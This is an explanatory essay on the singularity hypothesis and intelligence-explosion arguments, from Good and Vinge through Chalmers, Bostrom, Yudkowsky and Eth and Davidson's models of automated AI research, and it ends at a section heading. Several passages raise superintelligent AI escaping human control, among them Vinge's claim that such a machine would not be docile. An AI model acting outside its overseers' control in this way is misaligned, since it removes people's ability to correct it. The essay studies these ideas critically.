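# The singularity hypothesis and why some of AGI's own proponents fear its pace

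## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where it came from

The singularity hypothesis is that once machines can improve machine intelligence, each improvement will help produce the next, progress will speed up, and AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Its supporters expect this to cause such a sharp break in human history that the past will no longer be a useful guide to the future.

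The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it had little to do with the AI programs people were building. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names four young companies that now work on AI that improves itself, including one called Recursive. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, held a workshop on the subject in 2026. But AI researchers remain split on whether runaway self-improvement is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

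### Good's argument

The argument in its usual form comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. Most of his long paper is about how a brain or a machine might store meanings, and the part that people still quote is a few paragraphs near the start. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design better machines. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

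Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people, but he was not the first to expect them to do so. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and dates the first version of Good's idea to 1959.

Good did not explicitly say that the process would repeat; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the repetition as implicit in his wording. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine's ability to design a better one does not settle how much better the new machine will be or how long the design will take. Much of the later dispute is about these questions. If each new design is harder to find than the last, the series could slow down as easily as speed up, and Good gave no estimate either way.

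Good's conclusion was hopeful. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make it docile. The paper nevertheless opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", though Good changed his mind about this late in life. He put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world by one estimate, but was unsure whether its value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

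Good did answer one objection. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but he thought that if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. Later writers often share the assumption behind this reply, that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines.

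Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did. His technical guesses did better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement and had a strong command of ordinary language, which is a fair description of the leading systems today. (He also thought that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.)

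### The word "singularity" and Vinge's forecast

Good used the word "explosion". The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops being well defined. For example, 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. The term entered this subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before.

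This remark is Ulam's paraphrase of one conversation, and it does not mention thinking machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. Writers on AI often quote it as an early forecast of superintelligent machines, but it does not support that reading.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, joined the word to Good's argument. In a 1983 essay, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes, he likened the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He made the full case ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge, too, thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge the essential thing was minds greater than human ones, and he saw four routes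 to them:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human minds would be easier. He expected rapid change by analogy with the step from animals to people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can work, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass people roughly as much as people surpass animals. For the same reason, he did not expect Good's machine to be docile, and thought it would no more be humankind's tool than people are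 the tools of rabbits.

Vinge expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and "the human era" to end shortly after. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so he gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He kept to that range in notes he added in 2003, which appear in the 2013 reprint, *Technological Singularity*.

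At the end of 2026, the thirty years are up and the wider window has four years left. Two terms help in judging the forecast. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines both terms differently. It requires only a median person's ability for AGI, but a superintelligence must outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person but does nothing else, meets none of these definitions.

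Superintelligence had not arrived by 2023. When Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* revisited Vinge's forecast that year, researchers and investors were still pursuing AGI. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The feats they list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks. The thirty-year version of the forecast therefore failed, unless one counts the methods behind today's models as the "technological means" Vinge had in mind. The version that ends in 2030 is still open and looks much less eccentric than it did in 1993.

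Vinge's reasoning has held up less well than his dates. He relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which turned out to be slower than the growth in hardware spending or the improvement in algorithms. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Over the past decade, spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year.

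Some of the people building the technology believe the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard" takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft" one, which takes decades or more than a century. Altman's statement is hard to check because it fits either kind.

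### Three things people call "the singularity"

The word "singularity" covers three different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of self-improving AI, separated them into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and complained that people mash them into "Singularity paste".

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological advances speed up further advances, in a pattern regular enough to extrapolate. Ray Kurzweil uses it to forecast when specific advances will arrive. One can accept this view without expecting a runaway increase in machine intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), Toby Walsh points to decades of exponential improvement in computer chips and expects AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he thinks a runaway is improbable. He also wants governments and researchers to start planning now for the effects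 on work and war, which assumes that people can foresee at least some of those effects.

The *horizon* is a limit on prediction. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He argues that to know where it will move, you must play chess at its level, and that likewise nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do. Someone could accept this argument and still believe that technology in general is slowing down and that engineers will build the superhuman mind laboriously by hand. The example doesn't depend on machines improving themselves, since Deep Blue never designed a successor. A milder version gives the horizon no fixed date. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More describes a horizon that moves forward as people do, though the distance they can see ahead may shrink.

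The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, and it doesn't require progress to have been accelerating already. A reader of a later essay by More objected that American productivity rose 110 percent in the 35 years up to 1985 but only 79 percent in the 35 years after, whereas a smooth approach to a singularity would show growth speeding up. A reply in the same discussion granted the point and added that many believers expect a break in the trend instead. Someone with that view can believe that progress has been disappointing for decades and will explode once machines take over AI research. They also need not accept the horizon, the idea that we can't predict what lies beyond the singularity, since the claim that machine intelligence will climb until it meets physical limits is such a prediction.

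The strong forms of the three views conflict. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who predicts the year 2099 by extending today's hardware curve past the arrival of superhuman AI is assuming that the future stays predictable and that the AI will not speed anything up.

### The hypothesis as three claims

Philosophers who argue about "the singularity hypothesis" usually mean the explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks it into a quantity that grows, a growth rate that accelerates, and a discontinuity in history that results. Put in terms that someone could check, it comes to this:

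1. AI can improve AI.
2. The improvement accelerates.
3. The result far exceeds human ability within years or months.

The first claim concerns *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which each AI system helps to build a better successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state. It traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky, who reserved it for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve. A chess program that plays against itself gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs, so it would not qualify. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term more broadly, to include loops that soon die out or only speed up research by a fixed factor.

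In a weak sense, the first claim is already true. AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation in neural networks, and it helps write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. None of this establishes the second claim. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, points out that even if AI systems get better at improving AI over a few generations, sustained acceleration need not follow.

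"Accelerates" needs some care as well. Under exponential growth a quantity doubles in equal times. That can be slower than it sounds. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even a doubling every two years would take twenty. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. In the simplest case,

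dI/dt = kI², which gives I(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)),

where I is the level of intelligence, k is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the next three, and the whole endless series is over within two years. Only this kind of growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

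No real quantity reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed. Population growth had slowed decades earlier, which the hyperbola did not predict despite fitting the past well. The same difficulty is worse for AI. Genewein and colleagues expect the forces that speed research up and those that slow it down to be hard to tell apart in the early phase, when a warning would be most useful. The answer also depends on how intelligence is measured. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a test of the second claim has to fix its measure first.

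The third claim specifies how far machines will surpass people and how quickly. Thorstad finds that most advocates imagine a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A common definition of an intelligence explosion is that years of progress happen within months. Progress could accelerate but the acceleration could end a little above human level, which would make the second claim true and the third false. Machines could also come to far exceed people through decades of human engineering, without runaway acceleration.

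People who take these claims seriously disagree about nearly all of them. David Chalmers and other philosophers argue for an intelligence explosion from a few general premises, while a newer argument starts from AI systems that already do AI research. Kurzweil and others hope that people will merge with their machines. Sceptics doubt that the improvement would keep accelerating, and some forecasters expect very fast change without an explosion. Some builders of AGI do expect an explosion and now want to slow AGI's development.

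## The philosophical case for an intelligence explosion

Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the premises behind that claim, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers works with three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is about as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

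1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. He qualifies every step of his argument, including the conclusion, with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

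In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, because AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still reject the singularity hypothesis in its usual form, in which machines pull far ahead within years or months. However, when Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, he included speed in his definition of a singularity, calling it a "rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence".

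Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which lets him set aside the objection that a simulated brain would lack a real mind. He admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck. In 2010 he thought that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Events since then have made this premise much more plausible.

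The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to make the resulting systems more intelligent. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't extendible on its own either, because once the simulation is accurate, more accuracy doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming look extendible, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Chalmers thinks that even if brain simulation came first, it would help people find one of these other methods.

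To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers needs a method that keeps working across the whole range of human ability, because his AI starts at the level of an average person and AI+ has to beat the best person alive. He says AI+ follows from the definition of an extendible method, but the definition doesn't quite guarantee that the method will extend that far. That it will is an empirical bet, though it looks like a good one, since developers have been extending machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, for years.

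### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's argument put as a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than its creators, and δ is the ratio of its intelligence to theirs. If AI₁ can design a machine more intelligent than itself by the same ratio, and each successor can do the same, then enough repetitions will reach any level of intelligence. With δ = 1.1, a gain of 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

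The step from each machine to the next depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table compares this case with one in which the thesis holds, with the first designers at 100.

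| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

In the right-hand column, every machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, as Good said, but the series never passes 121.4. Self-improvement can therefore continue forever without coming close to superintelligence.

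If the gains shrink more slowly, intelligence may grow without limit, but still too slowly in practice to count as an explosion. Suppose the first generation gains 10 percent and later ones gain a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on. Intelligence eventually exceeds any limit, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold within one family of systems, for as many steps as superintelligence requires, which makes it harder to refute. But it is still a claim about how machines will behave over dozens of generations, and logic can't settle it. Like Walsh, Chalmers concedes that the result depends on how intelligence is measured, so he requires a measure that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

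His direct evidence for the thesis is brief. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. If small differences between designers make such large differences to what they design, a 10 percent gain might well lead to a next gain of more than 10 percent. This is thin support for a premise that has to hold 49 times in a row. Thorstad, who named it the "observational argument", objects that it relies on a single moment early in the history of computing and treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing.

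### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers classes diminishing returns as a *structural obstacle* rather than a defeater, because they would make the third premise false if they set in early. The other two structural obstacles are that people may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, and that they may not be intelligent enough to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds the first of these unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. He answers the second with his case for the first two premises. He regards diminishing returns as the most serious of the three.

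Another obstacle is that the ability that keeps improving itself may not be one that anybody cares about. Chalmers shows that the argument works without the word "intelligence". If better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability explodes, but the ability to do science, win wars or be happy explodes only if it is correlated with programming ability. The correlation can be indirect, because programming ability only has to go along with the capacity to *create* systems that have the other ability. A program that is hopeless at chemistry might still be able to write one that is good at it. Chalmers expects enough of these correlations to make an explosion interesting, but says that how many there are is an open question.

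The defeaters proper are reasons that an existing ability might go unused. Some are circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage. Others involve motives. People may not want to build AI+, governments may prevent it by law or force, or the machines may decide that creating successors is not in their interest. Chalmers thinks these motivational defeaters are the most likely reason a singularity would not happen. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

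A supporter might reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would be enough to overcome any reluctance. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first, but if others already exist, they may be able to stop it.

### Faster minds and smarter minds

Chalmers argues that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. In a pure speed explosion, each machine is faster than the last but no more intelligent.

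He quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs of human ability take over the research. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. By the tenth, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. If each new generation is also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence grows without bound by the end of the four years. Physical limits would stop both processes, as Chalmers says, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are close to those limits.

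The sum comes to four years only if all of the work speeds up with the machines. Suppose one of the two years is spent waiting for chip factories, which don't run any faster when the designers think faster. Successive doublings then take 24, 18, and 15 months, and never less than 12. That is still very fast exponential growth, but it never becomes an explosion. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article as obsolete.

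Chalmers credits the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of machine learning theory. But the model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is mainly about the number of researchers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

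dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In words, money adds machine researchers to the community, at a rate that depends on the price of computing, and a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast. The constant A is chosen to make the human community on its own double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because of the c² term, growth is hyperbolic, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any spending above zero. The amount spent has surprisingly little effect on that date. If a year's budget buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community at starting prices, Solomonoff calculates that c reaches infinity in about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 21½ years.

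Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted that the research community would grow only a hundredfold in those 11 years. Guessing at hardware prices, he put the starting point in 2025, provided someone had worked out the software by then. The model depends on its second equation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however much they have already discovered. Solomonoff saw that this would require technologies nobody had yet thought of, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would arrive.

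### Bostrom's equation

Chalmers counts generations and says little about how long each one takes. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, takes up the question of time: once a machine reaches human level, how soon will it be far above it? He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He concedes that a moderate or fast takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion". He still thinks a slow one improbable, and reasons from this equation:

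rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. The equation can't be false, because it only defines recalcitrance. Bostrom's substantive claim is his prediction of how the two quantities will change around human-level intelligence.

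Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two phases. At first, most of the effort comes from people, and a machine that has just reached human level will attract more researchers and more money. Later, the system does most of the work of improving itself. He calls the point at which its own contribution exceeds everyone else's the *crossover*. After that, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

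The crossover may be further off than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If its staff spend half a percent of their working time searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so the next one arrives only 1.0005 times sooner. Google's product does help Google improve it, but far too little for anyone to notice. The guide also looks at whether more effort brings faster progress in the first phase. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, yet the measures of progress it found showed surprisingly little effect. Its author had not looked into the matter closely, so this is weak evidence at most.

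As for recalcitrance, Bostrom thinks it is high for most ways of raising human intelligence. Better diet, for example, helps a great deal where people are malnourished and hardly at all elsewhere. For machines he gives several reasons why it could be low, or even fall, at just the point where they reach human level:

- **Algorithms.** One missing insight may have held up an otherwise complete system, which would then leap past human level when somebody found it. People may also misjudge the distances involved. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the "village idiot" and Einstein look like opposite ends of the scale of intelligence but are almost the same point on the scale of possible minds.
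- **Content.** A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at computer speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
- **Hardware.** Twice the money buys twice the computers, and these can run twice as many copies. A program that ran on one PC could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars.

The argument about content has held up poorly. A commenter in the same reading group asked why a machine would reach human level without first having read most of the internet. Developers did roughly what the question implied, training language models on vast amounts of internet text while the models were still well below human level in most respects, so those easy gains were largely used up early. The assumption of a cheap PC was also wrong. Bostrom had noted that the first human-level machine might instead come from a large project with expensive supercomputers,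 which nobody could multiply by a thousand at short notice. The remaining argument is about algorithms, where Bostrom himself found recalcitrance hard to predict.

The equation shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, and that it initially improves at a rate of 100 percent a year.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
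|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | hyperbolic | just under 1 year |
| stays the same | exponential | about 7 years |
| rises in proportion | linear | 999 years |

All three systems improve themselves, and all three start at the same speed.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is hyperbolic. He supposes that before the crossover a constant amount of human effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling as ability rises. He then lets this continue after the crossover, with the system's own effort added to the human effort. The time it takes to reach m times the crossover level works out as

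18 × log₂(2m/(m + 1)) months.

The first doubling takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7 and the third 2.7. A thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, and at 18 months the formula reaches infinity.

Bostrom offers this only as an example, and its falling recalcitrance comes entirely from assuming that the effort behind past progress was constant. Thorstad objects that effort was growing all along, in which case the same history is compatible with recalcitrance that stays level or rises. *Superintelligence 6* finds other unstated assumptions that the chapter needs, including that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom himself concludes that the shape of the curve is not well known, and that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely but a slow one remains possible.

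### Yudkowsky on returns to reinvested thought

Chalmers supports his key premise with one remark about Turing, and Bostrom offers a list of possibilities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence of what happens when intelligence is improved. He treats the problem as one of investment and asks how large the return is. A mind uses thought to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, which yield more thought that it can reinvest.

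He introduces it through the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he insists that he is not arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without that delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how long it takes to arrive.

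The table of generations above can be read in the same way. When every gain is 10 percent, the increments are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, so each is 1.1 times the last. In the failing sequence they are 10, 5.5 and 2.9, and k is only about a half. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- **A fizzle, with k below 1.** Each further step in ability takes exponentially more work. If a million units of work yield a gain of 6, the logarithm of a million, then adding those 6 to the million and trying again yields about 6.000003.
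- **Combustion, with k slightly above 1.** AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he has debated the question at length.
- **An explosion, with k well above 1 and quick returns.** The AI makes large gains by rewriting its own software or renting more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

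Yudkowsky defends the third. He argues that economic history is a poor guide because people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Farming, science and computers made humanity richer, but nobody could use the proceeds to buy faster neurons or a larger skull. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He remarks that the dominant species on the planet does not have the fastest neurons, and he expects most of the gain to come from better algorithms rather than speed.

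Yudkowsky draws evidence from human evolution. If intelligence became steeply harder to increase, each step in human ancestry should have taken much longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection is also very inefficient, because it relies on random mutation and involves no planning. If it still produced steady returns, Yudkowsky reasons, minds that deliberately redesign themselves should do better. And since each improvement would also make them better at redesigning themselves, steady returns would become accelerating ones. In Bostrom's terms, evolution suggests that recalcitrance was roughly constant while the effort came from outside, and self-improvement makes the effort grow.

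Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. So human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware, which counts against the view that every step up in ability takes exponentially more computing power.

Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of the human brain that better algorithms increased the returns on additional brain tissue. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Among human ancestors, the brain grew even as its algorithms improved. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people who get more efficient lamps may spend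 more on lighting.

I think the evidence from evolution is the best that the philosophical case has, but it is weaker than he needs.

Yudkowsky raises most of the difficulties himself. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, and steady progress may have depended on that increase. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the returns on size had levelled off. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence was not too hard to evolve.

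The hardest problem for this argument is language. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't partly because people can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned. If most of the human advantage came from crossing that threshold, which can happen only once, a further gain in intelligence might not bring anything comparable. Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely crossed it, and that machines able to copy whole skills to one another would share knowledge far better than people do with speech. He grants that this might still bring much less than the first crossing did.

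Even a perfect record of evolution would not show how hard it is to engineer a better AI, because that difficulty is, as he says, almost certainly different from the difficulty of evolving a better brain. He is betting that the difficulty rises no faster for AI engineering than it did for evolution. He calls his own predictions vague and qualitative, and proposes that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in and say which historical facts would refute it.

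## The case from AI that does AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the kind of curve that Yudkowsky asked for, but for a narrower process than the one Good described. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, they count research labour instead. Better AI software lets the same chips do more AI research, which improves the software further. This loop becomes an explosion only if each improvement supplies more than enough labour to find the next one, and researchers can try to estimate whether it does from past progress. Later work cites their report, including *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

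*Software* here means everything in an AI system except the chips, including the design of the neural network, the training methods, the data, and the "scaffolding", which is ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. *Compute* is the computing power used to train models, run them or test research ideas. Eth and Davidson hold compute fixed from the day AI takes over the research. Companies would keep buying chips, so this assumption makes an explosion harder to get. They make it to isolate the loop that could run fastest, since a better training method can run on chips that a company already owns.

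### From automated research to millions of researchers

*AI R&D automation* is the share of AI research and engineering that AI does instead of people. Eth and Davidson's argument starts from the point where that share reaches 100 percent. AI could then do the work of any remote researcher at a leading company, from choosing the question and designing the experiment to writing the code and judging the result. Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up well before that point. If AI does 95 percent of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the other 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much of their attention as before.

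The number of automated researchers could be very large because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Eth and Davidson estimate that in 2025 a company with enough compute to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips, each producing about ten words a second. The number rises as models grow. Under the usual rule for training language models efficiently, a developer with 100 times the compute trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. Each copy needs ten times as much compute to run, but the developer has 100 times as much, so it can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expect the total to be in the millions by the time AI can do all of the research.

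But each copy may do much less work than a human researcher. The first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson reply that this would not last long, since the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling by about three quarters each year. They guess that full automation would cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

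The follow-up paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) examines this first jump more closely. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI copies replace each researcher and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. They expect software progress to speed up by a factor of only about 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and fixed compute limits the number of experiments they can run.

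Even an eightfold jump would be a one-off. It would make progress faster, but it doesn't settle whether progress would then keep accelerating.

### Why one number decides the outcome

To illustrate the problem, Eth and Davidson imagine an AI that writes research papers. One copy writes one paper a month, and after two months its papers contain enough ideas to run two copies on the same chips. Ideas then get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

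Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Two copies finish the second in a month and a half, and four copies finish the third in just over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows if it takes more.

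The *returns to software research*, r, expresses this as a single number: how many times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research effort ever put into it. Write S for the quality of the software and C for cumulative effort, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. Then

S = C^r.

For S to double, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research, work gets done at a rate proportional to S, which is now twice what it was. Each doubling therefore takes

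2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. In the example of the papers, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The next table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | about 27 years |
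| 1 | the same time | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | just over 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | just under 20 months |

Progress can still be fast in the near term when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. They say this is in the same range as the yearly growth of today's leading systems from software and hardware combined.

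### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

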